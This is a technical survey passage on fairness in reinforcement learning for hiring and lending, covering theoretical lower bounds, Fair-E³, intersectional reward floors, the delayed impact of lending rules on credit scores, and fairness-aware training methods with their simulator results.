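The main negative result uses a simple environment of 20 states in a row. The action "right" moves the agent one state along, or keeps it in place if it is already in the last state, and "left" sends it back to the start. The reward is 0.5 per step in every state except the last, where it is either 0.5 or 1.

If the last state pays 0.5, the two actions are equally good everywhere, and a fair learner has to choose between them at random forever. If it pays 1, "right" is better everywhere. The learner cannot know which is true until it reaches the last state, so until then it must give each action a probability of one half. To get there it needs 19 moves to the right in a row, and a single "left" undoes all its progress. On average this takes

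$$2^{20} - 2 = 1{,}048{,}574$$

steps. A learner without the rule can go right 19 times and find out. Each extra state roughly doubles the fair learner's average. If each state also has a second action that leads back to the start, the average for 20 states rises to about 1.7 billion.

For a firm, this would mean recruiting from an unfamiliar pool 19 times in a row before learning whether doing so improves its workforce. If it went back to its usual recruits even once, it would have to start over. Real firms rarely lose all their progress so easily. The chain is a worst case, and shows only that no fair algorithm can guarantee fast learning in every environment.

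Jabbari and colleagues derive three lower bounds from this, for environments with $n$ states and $k$ actions. The learner must become $\epsilon$-optimal, meaning the average long-term value of the states it visits falls short of the optimal policy's average by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a state's value is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and an $\epsilon$ of 1/8 permits a shortfall of a quarter of that maximum. Theorems 3 and 4 hold for any $\epsilon$ below 1/8, provided that $\gamma > 1/2$ and $\delta < 1/4$.

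| Theorem | Rule | Steps needed in the worst case, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Exact | $k^n$ |
| 4 | Approximate-choice, $\alpha < 1/4$ | $\big(k/(1+k\alpha)\big)^n$ |
| 5 | Approximate-action, $\alpha < 1/8$ | $k^{c/(1-\gamma)}$, for any $c$ between 1/2 and 1 |

(Theorem 5 also requires $\gamma$ to exceed both 0.9 and $c$, and $\epsilon$ to be below $(1-e^{c-1})/16$.)

Approximate-choice fairness helps only a little. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner can go right 55% of the time, which cuts the average on the 20-state chain to about 190,000 steps. The average still grows exponentially with the chain's length.

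Under approximate-action fairness, the exponent no longer depends on the number of states. Because of discounting, a reward many steps away hardly changes the value of today's action, so the rule stops applying to it. The exponent depends instead on $\gamma$, which determines how far ahead the learner must look. With two actions, $k^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ is 1,024 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $10^{30}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Learning therefore takes longest for a patient firm, for which long-term effects also matter most.

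The published proof of Theorem 5 has a gap. It uses a shorter version of the same chain, but "right" is never the worse action there, so the approximate-action rule as written allows a learner to favour it. The argument could be repaired by using two chains, each with an unknown reward at its end, where going left in one would lead to the start of the other. The learner could not tell which action was worse until it reached an end.

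### How Fair-E³ learns

The positive result is an algorithm, Fair-E³, that satisfies approximate-action fairness. It adapts E³, an earlier algorithm by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh that explicitly chooses at each stage whether to explore or to use what it has learned.

Fair-E³ divides states into known and unknown ones. From an unknown state, it picks actions uniformly at random for a fixed number of steps, about 44 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. This is always fair, because no action gets a higher probability than any other. A state becomes known after enough of these random trajectories for the algorithm to estimate the state's reward, where each action leads and each action's long-term value. The original E³ doesn't need the long-term values, but Fair-E³ cannot favour any action without them.

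In a known state, the algorithm discards every action whose estimated value is more than $\alpha$ below the best one. The remaining set is

$$\{a : Q^*(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') - \alpha\}$$

Any policy that uses only these actions satisfies approximate-action fairness, and the best such policy is optimal overall. A firm in this position could choose among its near-best pools for any reason.

The algorithm then computes two plans from the remaining actions. For the exploitation plan, it treats all unknown states as a dead end with no reward and looks for the highest return among the known ones. For the exploration plan, it sets the reward of known states to 0 and that of the dead end to 1, so the best plan is the quickest route to an unknown state. The algorithm simulates the exploration plan many times and follows it if the simulations reach an unknown state often enough. Otherwise, it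 follows the exploitation plan. When it reaches an unknown state, it goes back to random trajectories.

One of the two plans always works. If the optimal policy stays among known states, the exploitation plan can match it. If it leaves them, its actions are near-best and therefore still available, so a fair policy can use them to reach the unknown states.

Theorem 6 states that Fair-E³ becomes $\epsilon$-optimal after at most about

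$$\frac{H^{12}\, k^{H+5}\, n^5\, T^*_\epsilon}{m^4\,\epsilon^2}$$

steps. Here $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, $m$ is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$, and $T^*_\epsilon$ is roughly the time the optimal policy takes to settle into its long-run pattern. (The formula leaves out logarithmic factors, including one in the exponent of $k$.) The number of states now enters only as a fifth power. The numbers are still enormous. For the 20-state chain with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = \epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about $10^{29}$ steps even before multiplying by $T^*_\epsilon$, while random choice reaches the end in about a million. At these settings the guarantee improves on $2^n$ only with well over a hundred states. Jabbari and colleagues did not try to optimise the formula, and they ran no experiments, so how fast Fair-E³ learns in practice is unknown.

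### Why optimism breaks the rule

Many efficient learning algorithms explore optimistically, acting as if each uncertain option were as good as the evidence allows. Trying an option this way yields reward if it turns out well and information if it doesn't.

Suppose a firm has hired many people from pool A and estimates their average performance at between 0.65 and 0.75. It has hired only a few from pool B, whose average could be between 0.2 and 0.8. An optimistic learner compares the upper ends of these ranges and hires from B every time. If B's true average is 0.5, the firm has favoured the worse pool. A cautious firm that always hires from A also breaks the rule, because B might be better. While the firm doesn't know which pool is better, the exact rule requires it to give both an equal chance.

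Forbidding optimism may hurt the people a fairness rule ought to help. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built an optimistic résumé-screening algorithm and evaluated it on applications to a Fortune 500 firm. Among candidates with the same predicted chance of success, it prefers the one whose prediction is least certain. Applicants from groups the firm has seldom hired benefit, because the firm has less data on them. The table compares it with the firm's recruiters and with a conventional algorithm that picks the candidates with the best predictions:

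| Who selects for interview | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Optimistic algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring figures are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants the firm never interviewed would have done. Li and colleagues checked the figures with two other methods, and both algorithms again did better than the recruiters. The exact rule would forbid the optimistic algorithm whenever it chose an uncertain candidate who was in fact weaker than somebody it passed over. Giving equal chances to candidates the firm can't yet tell apart might also help under-represented groups, but the study did not test this.

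### What the rule still allows

A policy that chooses at random among the best actions in each state is optimal and always satisfies the exact rule. The rule therefore doesn't reduce the reward an agent can earn once it has finished learning. Its only disadvantage is that learning takes longer, although Jabbari and Wang, in their later work on gaps between groups, describe the 2017 result more broadly as an incompatibility between fairness and maximising utility.

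The rule never requires the firm to favour the better choice, which allows what Jabbari and colleagues call "conditional discrimination". A firm can hire from group A whenever A has the better candidate and toss a coin whenever B does. If each group has the better candidate half the time, A gets 75% of the jobs. The firm loses some reward this way, so a learner that only maximises reward would eventually stop. But the rule doesn't protect B from an employer willing to give up reward in order to discriminate. Jabbari and colleagues accept this and present the rule as a minimum that any fair system should meet. That makes the lower bounds more worrying, because even such a weak requirement slows learning so much.

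The one-step rule also lets an employer exclude a group entirely because its average quality is slightly lower. Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, give an example with two groups. Candidates from the first always have a quality of 1. Candidates from the second have a quality of 2 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. The rule lets the employer choose the first group every time, although the second would provide the better candidate in 40% of rounds. Under their alternative, calibrated fairness, the employer chooses each group with a probability equal to its chance of having the better candidate, which is 60% for the first and 40% for the second. This lowers the average quality of hires from 1 to 0.92. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their objection no longer applies when the employer can accurately judge each candidate's quality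 in advance.

A more basic problem is that the employer's reward defines merit. Suppose a consulting firm trains its hiring agent on client ratings, and clients give consultants from group B lower ratings for the same work. Hiring from group B then has a lower $Q^*$. The exact rule allows the firm to hire nobody from B and forbids it to favour B to correct for the clients' bias. The proofs still hold even though the reward is a biased measure of merit. Gajane and colleagues list this among the rule's known limits, noting that it assumes an accurate measure of quality and does nothing about biased data or past inequities.

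The assumption is hard to meet with hiring data. The algorithms in Li and colleagues' paper learn from whether a candidate would receive and accept an offer, which depends partly on the judgement of the firm's own interviewers. Li and colleagues cite research in which managers underestimated women's potential, and describe an Amazon screening tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". For a small group of hires, they could compare the algorithms' scores with performance ratings and promotions. The scores matched these measures better than those of a model that imitated the recruiters, but managers' judgements may influence the measures too. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, by Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), points out that a firm can observe the job performance only of people it hires, so it never finds out if it wrongly rejects someone.

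The rule may be inappropriate even when the measure is accurate. In Cimpean and colleagues' second example, a bank checks card payments for fraud. Payments from one continent may be fraudulent more often, but that alone may not justify checking more of that continent's customers. Cimpean and colleagues prefer to train on several fairness measures together and let the people responsible choose among the resulting policies. In their experiments, fairness between groups did not guarantee fairness between individuals, or vice versa.

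People can also manipulate the evidence of merit, for example when sellers on a platform inflate their own ratings. Zhang and Wang prove that a small total amount of manipulation can cause unfair decisions in a constant share of rounds without changing how fast the lost reward grows. Favouring one of two nearly equal sellers barely reduces the platform's reward, so a platform that monitors only its returns may not notice the unfairness. They propose demanding stronger evidence before favouring anyone, which requires an estimate of how much manipulation to expect.

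### From merit to the worst-off group

Jabbari and colleagues ended by asking whether any meaningful fairness rule would permit learning in a number of steps polynomial in every parameter. Two of them, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, later co-wrote *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025), which drops merit and instead considers how much reward each group receives.

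Each state has attributes, such as the demographics of a neighbourhood that may receive disaster relief. A function $g$ equals 1 in states that belong to a given group and 0 elsewhere, and the group's return counts only the reward from its own states:

$$V^g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\,g(s_t)\Big]$$

The agent maximises total return while keeping every group's return at or above a floor $c$. Setting $c$ as high as possible maximises the return of the worst-off group. Eaton and colleagues prefer this to requiring equal returns, which a system can achieve by making better-off groups worse off.

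A policy can treat women and men equally, and rich and poor equally, while neglecting poor women. But protecting every combination of 20 yes-or-no attributes means protecting about a million overlapping groups, which is too many for a method that keeps a separate Lagrange multiplier for each.

Eaton and colleagues set up the problem as a game between a learner and a "regulator". The regulator finds the group furthest below the floor and puts the entire penalty weight on it. The learner then trains on the adjusted reward with any ordinary algorithm, and the two steps repeat. The regulator does not have to check every group in turn if an optimisation procedure can find the worst-off one directly.

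When there are few enough states to list in a table, the number of steps grows polynomially with the number of states and with the logarithm of the number of groups, which is only about 14 for a million groups. A second algorithm handles very large state spaces when the groups are combinations of attributes and a standard algorithm can solve the underlying single-reward problem. A third algorithm, FairFictRL, is simpler and works for any groups. Each side responds to the average of the other's past choices, which eventually leads to a solution but can be extremely slow in the worst case.

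All three produce a mixture of policies that meets the floor on average, so a single policy in the mixture may leave a group with nothing, as happened with the dispatcher's 70/30 mix. To prevent this, Eaton and colleagues suggest penalising each policy's shortfalls without giving credit for its surpluses.

One test of FairFictRL used a small "rich get richer" network, in which well-connected nodes attract more connections. The agent moves between nodes or stays where it is. It receives a reward of 0.1 per step at nodes with one or two connections, 0.2 at nodes with three, and 0.3 at nodes with more. These three types of node are the groups. Without a floor, the agent went to a well-connected node and stayed there. With a floor of 0.04 per step, all three groups reached the floor within a few rounds of training.

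The floor reduces the total return by about a third. To earn 0.04 per step for the poorest group, the agent has to spend 40% of its time there, and the middle group takes another 20%. The total is then at most 0.20 per step, compared with 0.30 without a floor. As Eaton and colleagues raised the floor further, the groups' returns converged and the total kept falling. The test had only three groups, with no overlap between them, so it provides no evidence on how well the method works with a million.

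The 2017 rule and the 2025 floor can conflict. In this network, an agent at a poorly connected node always does better in the long run by moving towards a well-connected one, so the exact rule forbids it to favour staying. But the poorest group cannot reach the floor unless the agent makes long stays at poorly connected nodes.

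## Bank lending and the gap between groups over time

Repaying a loan usually makes it easier to borrow again, and defaulting makes it harder. A bank that treats two groups alike today may therefore widen the gap between them over a few years. The hiring rule accounted for long-term effects only through the firm's own return. In lending, researchers have also studied the effects on applicants.

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out how common fairness rules change the average credit score of a disadvantaged group. Their model covers a single round of lending and can be worked through by hand. Most later experiments with lending agents build on it.

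### A loan that costs the bank money and helps the borrower

Each applicant has a credit score and repays with probability $\rho$, which rises with the score. If the applicant repays, the bank earns $u_+$ and the score goes up by $c_+$. If the applicant defaults, the bank loses $u_-$ and the score goes down by $c_-$. The expected results of a loan are

$$\text{profit} = \rho\,u_+ - (1-\rho)\,u_- \qquad\qquad \text{score change} = \rho\,c_+ - (1-\rho)\,c_-$$

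An applicant whom the bank rejects keeps the same score.

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and raises the applicant's score by 75 points, while a default loses the bank 4 and lowers the score by 150. The bank avoids an expected loss only if the chance of repayment is at least 4/5, or 0.8, but the applicant's expected score rises as soon as that chance exceeds 150/225, or about 0.67. If the chance is 0.75, the bank expects to lose 0.25 on the loan (0.75 − 1), while the applicant's score rises by 18.75 points on average (56.25 − 37.5).

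Liu and colleagues assume that a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable for the bank than to raise the borrower's expected credit score, since a default loses the bank the sum it lent and a repayment earns it only the interest. Under this assumption, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, because it lends only to people who are likely enough to repay. But it also refuses many people whom a loan would probably help.

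An agent that looks further ahead may accept some applicants whose first loan loses money on average. Suppose the first loan loses 0.25 on average, but repaying it raises the applicant's chance of repaying the next one from 0.75 to 0.9. A second loan then earns the bank 0.5 on average. The applicant repays the first loan with probability 0.75, so the possibility of a second loan adds about 0.34 to the expected return at $\gamma = 0.9$. The bank gains about 0.09 overall, provided the customer doesn't go to a competitor for the second loan.

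### How a fairness rule can hurt the group it protects

Two rules are common in group fairness. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. That share is the true positive rate, or recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{applicants who get a loan and repay it}}{\text{applicants who would repay a loan}}$$

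An example shows how much the results of the two can differ. Group A makes up 18% of applicants and group B 82%. The profits and score changes per loan follow from the figures above.

| Chance of repaying | Group A, per 100 people | Group B, per 100 people | Profit per loan | Score change per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 70 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 10 | −0.25 | +18.75 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 20 | −2 | −60 |

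The bank picks the most profitable policy that each rule allows:

| Lending rule | Loans per 100 people, A and B | Average score change, A and B | Profit per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 and 70 | +10.5 and +36.8 | 30.5 |
| Demographic parity | 70 and 70 | −3.8 and +36.8 | 18.8 |
| Equality of opportunity | 40 and 50.5 | +14.3 and +26.5 | 21.6 |
| Raise A's scores at a limited loss | 40 and 70 | +14.3 and +36.8 | 29.6 |

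Without a fairness rule, both groups gain, but B gains far more, so the gap between them grows by 26 points. Demographic parity leaves A worse off than if the bank had lent to nobody in the group. Group B is so much larger that the bank would rather lend to 30 people in A who will probably default than turn away reliable customers in B. If the bank applied the same rule again, it would start with an even weaker group A.

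Equality of opportunity works better for group A here because lending to people unlikely to repay does little to raise recall. The bank therefore stops lending in A after the 40 people whom a loan helps. It also turns away about 20 reliable borrowers per 100 people in B, which narrows the gap without helping anyone in A.

Liu and colleagues propose the alternative in the last row. The bank maximises the average score of group A and accepts a limited loss of profit, without considering group B. In this example, the rule gives A the best available result, does not affect B and costs the bank 3% of its profit, compared with 38% for demographic parity and 29% for equality of opportunity. But the bank has to know how loans change people's scores, which neither of the other rules requires.

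Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each raise or lower the disadvantaged group's scores, and that in some cases parity raises them while equality of opportunity lowers them. Equality of opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, A. This can happen when a few people in A are almost certain to repay and the rest are almost certain to default. A profit-maximising bank already lends to nearly everyone in A who would repay, perhaps a larger share than in B. The rule requires the two shares to be equal, so the bank may lend to fewer people in A.

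"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" compared profit maximisation, demographic parity and equality of opportunity as lending rules, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores ranged from 300 to 850, and the population was 18% Black and 82% white. The paper estimated repayment rates from which borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the following 18 to 24 months. When the loss from a default was four times the profit from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equality of opportunity changed it by about as much as profit maximisation did. When the loss was ten times the profit, neither fairness rule lowered the average, because the bank lent more cautiously to everyone. The repayment data are real, but the paper assumed that a borrower's score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default.

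The case for fairness rules is stronger if the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. It then lends too little to people who would repay, so a rule that increases lending is less likely to make it lend too much. Liu and colleagues prove that such errors widen the range of situations in which the rules help.

### The price of closing the gap at once

Jabbari and Wang start from the same model, but their fairness rule limits the gap between the groups' average scores instead of equalising loans. They sort applicants into four categories, shown here with the figures from the worked example:

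| Category | Bank's expected profit | Expected score change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | Positive | Positive | Chance of 0.9: +0.5 and +52.5 |
| Investment candidate | Negative | Positive | Chance of 0.75: −0.25 and +18.75 |
| Unprofitable and degrading | Negative | Negative | Chance of 0.4: −2 and −60 |
| Extractive candidate | Positive | Negative | None at these settings |

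Extractive candidates are people whose loans are expected to profit the bank but harm the borrower. They cannot exist while the bank's threshold for lending is higher than the threshold at which borrowers benefit. If a default cost the bank only 1 instead of 4, perhaps because it held collateral, it would lend to anyone with a chance of repaying above 0.5. An applicant with a 0.6 chance would then earn the bank 0.2 on average but lose 15 points on average.

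Jabbari and Wang prove that fairness can cost a bank almost all its profit in a single round, using two groups with nearly the same score. In a version with simple numbers, scores go from 0 to 1. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 0.1 and earns the bank 1, while a default lowers the score by 0.1 and loses the bank 1. Everyone in group A has a score of 0.5 and always repays. Everyone in group B scores slightly less and repays half the time, so loans to B change neither the bank's profit nor B's average score. Every loan to A earns money and widens the gap between the groups' average scores. If the permitted gap is 0.01, the bank can lend to only about 10% of A and loses about 90% of the profit it could have made. The profit approaches zero as the permitted gap shrinks to zero.

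Nobody in B benefits when the bank denies loans to A. The rule limits the gap between the groups, and in a single round the bank can keep that gap small only by stopping A from improving. The example is also artificial, because a tiny difference in score comes with a huge difference in repayment.

To cover groups with almost identical distributions, the proof adds many people who are certain to default. Suppose they make up 99% of each group and only the remaining 1% differ as before. The bank still loses 90% of its profit if the permitted gap is 0.0001. If the gap is 0.001 or more, it loses nothing, because lending to all the good borrowers in A moves the group's average by only 0.001. When the groups are nearly identical, the bank therefore loses much of its profit only if the limit is very strict. This second result also covers only policies that never lend to unprofitable and degrading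 applicants.

### Investing over many rounds

The profit a bank gives up for fairness can become small over a long period. Jabbari and Wang's basic idea is to lend to investment candidates as well as profitable applicants. The bank loses money on some of these loans at first, but the borrowers' scores tend to rise, and they become profitable customers.

The gap closes because scores have a maximum. Suppose the average borrower starts at 80 out of 100 in group A and at 60 in group B, and both gain a point per round. A reaches 100 after 20 rounds and stops, and B catches up after 40. Without the maximum, A would stay 20 points ahead. The cap is realistic for credit scores, but the argument does not extend to gaps in wealth or income, which have no such limit.

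The upward drift matters just as much. By definition, a loan raises the expected score of everyone in the two categories the bank lends to. But an unlucky run of defaults can drop a borrower into the unprofitable and degrading category, where the bank stops lending and the score stays low permanently. Jabbari and Wang address this risk in two ways.

In the first version, scores change after every loan, and the bank keeps lending only to people who have repaid so far. With a probability of at least 99%, the gap eventually shrinks by at least $\beta/2$, where $\beta$ is a lower bound on A's initial lead among people worth lending to. The price of fairness falls to the order of the default rate, as long as the permitted gap is large enough to cover, among other things, the people to whom the bank never lends. The proof assumes that

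- each successful loan cuts a borrower's chance of default by at least two thirds;
- people with the maximum score always repay;
- nobody worth lending to has a chance of default above $\beta/(N x_{\max})$, where $x_{\max}$ is the maximum score and $N$ is a large constant.

The last assumption is very restrictive. With scores up to 100 and a lead of 10 points, the chance of default must be below 10% even before dividing by $N$, so the applicant with a 25% chance of default would not qualify. Under that limit, investment candidates could exist only if a default cost the bank more than nine times the profit on a repaid loan.

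In the second version, the bank makes several loans to each person before adjusting the score by the average result, so that good and bad luck largely cancel out. The gap can then become as small as desired and the price falls to zero, again with a probability of at least 99% and if the permitted gap covers the people who never get loans. The number of loans needed for each adjustment is at least

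$$m = 5\,(c_+ + c_-)\,\log T$$

over $T$ rounds. If a repayment adds 2 points and a default takes off 1, then 100 rounds require about 70 loans per person before each adjustment, which is far more than most people ever take out. This proof also assumes that the expected score change is a positive whole number at every score. Read literally, that means a loan helps everyone on average, so there would be no unprofitable and degrading applicants at all.

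Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. They drew scores between 0 and 100 from two bell curves with different averages, let the chance of repayment rise in a straight line with the score, and compared four policies:

- a short-sighted policy that maximised profit in each round;
- an investment policy that maximised expected score growth;
- a policy with separate cut-offs for the two groups and a small permitted gap;
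- a policy that forced the expected gap to zero in every round.

The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more in total than any of the others. This is encouraging because the straight-line repayment curve violates the assumption about falling default risk. But the short-sighted policy is a weak baseline. A bank that planned 100 rounds ahead purely for profit might earn more than all four policies, and the simulation does not show how much more.

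Scores in this model change only through loans. In practice, a recession can lower them even if every lending decision is sound. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) allows for this in its lending simulator by adding a drift of −1, 0 or 1, independent of the bank's decisions. A downward drift could cancel the improvement that the investment policies depend on.

### Putting credit scores into the reward

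Researchers train agents in simulators to study many rounds of lending without strong assumptions. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used *ML-fairness-gym*, Google Research's set of components for building such simulators, in their 2020 paper *Fairness is not Static*. In the lending simulator, applicants arrive one at a time from two groups with unequal scores. The agent sees each applicant's group and score and decides whether to lend. Repayment raises the applicant's score and the bank's profit, and default lowers both. The paper helped establish that being fair at every step doesn't guarantee a fair result over time.

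Blandin and Kash, in *Fairness Over Utilities Via Multi-Objective Rewards*, a 2022 workshop paper, respond by putting the result they want directly into the reward:

$$R = \lambda_C R_C + \lambda_Q R_Q + \lambda_F R_F$$

The reward is an ordinary weighted sum of three terms. $R_C$ is the lender's profit on the current application, $R_Q$ is the applicant's credit score afterwards, and $R_F$ is higher the closer the two groups' scores are. $R_Q$ and $R_F$ range from 0 to 1.

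They tested it on a small repeat-loan problem with credit scores of 0, 1 or 2. The lender has limited cash, so it can't approve everybody, and repaying a loan is less likely to raise the score of a disadvantaged applicant than of an advantaged one. The problem is small enough to compute the best policy for each reward exactly, so errors in learning play no part. One of the policies maximises profit under an equality-of-opportunity constraint, which keeps approval rates for well-qualified applicants in the two groups within five percentage points. The table gives averages over 5,000 episodes of ten steps:

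| What the lender maximises | Profit | Score, disadvantaged group | Score, advantaged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.937 | 0.648 | 0.745 | 0.097 |
| Profit under the constraint | 0.860 | 0.531 | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| Profit and scores | 0.625 | 0.883 | 0.782 | 0.101 |
| Profit, scores and equality | 0.278 | 0.906 | 0.839 | 0.067 |

The constraint lowered both groups' scores and nearly doubled the gap. This broke the no-harm principle, under which a fairness measure may not make any group worse off to bring groups closer together. The constraint equalises approvals, but in this problem the same approval helps a disadvantaged applicant less, so the groups still end up with different results.

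Both new rewards raised the scores of both groups but reduced the lender's profit, by 33% when the reward included scores and by 70% when it also included equality. Rewarding scores without equality left the gap about the same size but put the disadvantaged group ahead.

The three-part reward does not automatically satisfy the no-harm principle. Suppose each group applies half the time and the agent could lower the better-off group's score by one point. Average $R_Q$ would fall by 0.25 and $R_F$ would rise by 0.5, so with equal weights these two terms together would reward the change. The agent did not do this in the test, but the incentive disappears only if $\lambda_F$ is below half of $\lambda_Q$. Even then, the agent might accept a loss for one group for a larger gain for the other. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, prove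 that the approach respects the principle under suitable settings. A designer who picks the weights for other reasons, such as limiting the lender's losses, may not have that guarantee.

### Penalising the update or correcting the reward

Fairness can also enter through the training algorithm. Many of these experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a neural-network policy in small steps. For each decision it estimates the advantage $A(s,a)$, the amount by which the return from that action exceeds the policy's usual return in that state, and it makes actions with a high advantage more likely. In 2022 Yu and colleagues proposed lowering the advantage whenever the groups are too far apart:

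$$A_{\text{fair}}(s_t,a_t) = A(s_t,a_t) - \beta_1 \max\big(|\Delta_t| - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the current gap between the groups, $\tau$ is the gap the designer tolerates and $\beta_1$ is the weight of the penalty. The reward itself stays the same. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use this form of the method in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. When the gap concerns people's ability to repay, they base the penalty on the next step's gap, because a loan cannot affect the current one.

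Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, leave the training algorithm alone and change what it learns from. A bisimulation metric measures how differently two situations behave. For an applicant with score $s_i$ from group $g_i$ and another with score $s_j$ from group $g_j$, the distance is

$$d = |R(s_i,g_i) - R(s_j,g_j)| + \gamma\, W(\text{next states})$$

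The first term is the difference in expected reward under the current policy, and $W$ is the distance between the situations that are likely to follow. The difference in the long-term return from the two applicants can never exceed $d$. If training brings $d$ close to zero for matching applicants, the agent earns nearly the same from both groups and has little reason to prefer either. (Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues call this demographic parity too, although it concerns equal returns and not equal approval rates.)

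To shrink the first term, the method adds a learned correction to the bank's reward. It compares people at the same rank within their groups, such as the top quarter of each, because the groups' scores may barely overlap. An optional second step changes the credit scores the agent sees, but not the real ones. In the experiments, these altered scores rose more when disadvantaged borrowers repaid and fell less when they defaulted.

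The table shows results from the lending simulator after training, averaged over ten runs, with 10,000 applications per episode. The credit gap is roughly how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other's.

| Lender | Return | Recall, groups 1 and 2 | Credit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, profit only | 3,869 | 0.95 and 0.42 | 3.02 |
| Classifier with equality of opportunity | 3,794 | 0.83 and 0.73 | 2.71 |
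| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 3,440 | 0.94 and 0.72 | 2.52 |
| PPO with Yu and colleagues' penalty | 3,366 | 0.87 and 0.84 | 2.31 |
| PPO with the bisimulation method | 3,583 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 2.24 |

The bisimulation method's return was 7% lower than the profit-only agent's. The penalty method's was 13% lower, and its results also varied widely from run to run. A fifth fairness method, ELBERT-PO, performed about as well as bisimulation, with a return of 3,636 and a credit gap of 2.28. Correcting the reward alone gave practically the same figures as correcting it and also changing the scores that the agent sees.

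The classifier aims for equal recall, yet the two groups' recall ended ten points apart. Recall can be equal in each round but unequal over an episode. Suppose it is 60% for both groups early on and 90% later. If group 1 has 100 would-be repayers early and 300 later, its overall recall is 82.5%. If group 2 has 200 in each period, its overall recall is 75%.

Perfect recall is limited evidence of good lending, because recall ignores loans that go bad. A bank that approved every application would also score 1.00 for both groups, and the bisimulation agents may be doing something close to that. Their returns held up well, which suggests that indiscriminate lending loses little money in this simulator. It would lose far more where defaults are common or expensive.

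In a second version of the simulator, repayment also depends on how conscientious the applicant is, which the credit score does not show. The bisimulation agent earned 2,116 in this version and the profit-only PPO agent earned 2,013, while the credit gap fell from 2.54 to 1.55. Fairness may cost the bank little here because a low score is weaker evidence that an applicant will default, so a bank that relies on scores turns away many people who would repay. However, a profit-only agent trained with a deep version of Q-learning earned 2,131, so fairness did not clearly raise profit.

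*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found in another bank-loan simulation that adding a familiar fairness rule to a long-term objective did not reliably produce long-term fairness. Its method handles fairness at each step separately, by reversing the agent's low-confidence decisions when the opposite decision would be fairer. Without that step, training for long-term fairness could not guarantee short-term fairness.

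### When the bank sees only the loans it makes

Most of these methods measure the gap using information that a real bank lacks. A simulator can compute whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but a bank, like the hiring firm, finds out only about the people it accepts. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Valdrighi and colleagues show that measuring fairness on accepted applicants alone can be useless. Equality of opportunity compares the share of would-be repayers that the bank accepts in each group. If the bank counts only the people it accepted, that share is 100% in every group. The measured gap is then always zero, so an agent that relies on it gets no signal to change its lending decisions.

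One alternative is to train a second model to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Errors in its predictions then distort the measured gap. For the gap in ability to repay between groups 1 and 0,

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_1 e_1 - r_0 e_0)$$

where $r$ is the share of a group that the bank rejects and $e$ is the average error of the predictions for those people. Suppose the bank rejects 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and the model overestimates repayment by ten percentage points in both. The measured gap is then off by three points, although the model is equally wrong about each group. To keep the true gap within a limit $\omega$, it is enough to keep both the measured gap and the distortion within $\omega/2$.

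The bank can't check the predictions directly, so the algorithm, SELLF, estimates their error from accepted applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it rejects. It also penalises the policy for letting accepted and rejected applicants become too different. The agent therefore accepts some doubtful applicants partly to learn from them. The theory requires that anyone the bank might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. A strict cut-off score would not meet this requirement.

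The lending simulator uses credit scores from 1 to 10, which rise by one after a repayment and fall by one after a default. A repaid loan earns 0.2 and a default costs 0.8, so lending breaks even on average when the chance of repayment is 0.8, as in the worked example. Each agent starts with 1,000, and the table shows its profit on top of that amount. The gap is the difference in recall between groups, and the target is a gap of at most 0.05.

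| Agent | True gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, profit only | 0.38 | 625 |
| Yu and colleagues' penalty, accepted applicants only | 0.37 | 627 |
| Yu and colleagues' penalty, true gap known | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |
| SELLF with firm rejections | 0.05 | 326 |

Without information on rejected applicants, the penalty had almost no effect. In Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' simulator, where recall for both groups was known, the same method left a gap of only 0.06. SELLF met the target without information on rejected applicants and earned more than the penalty did with it. Valdrighi and colleagues attribute the higher profit to SELLF lending more readily to risky applicants.

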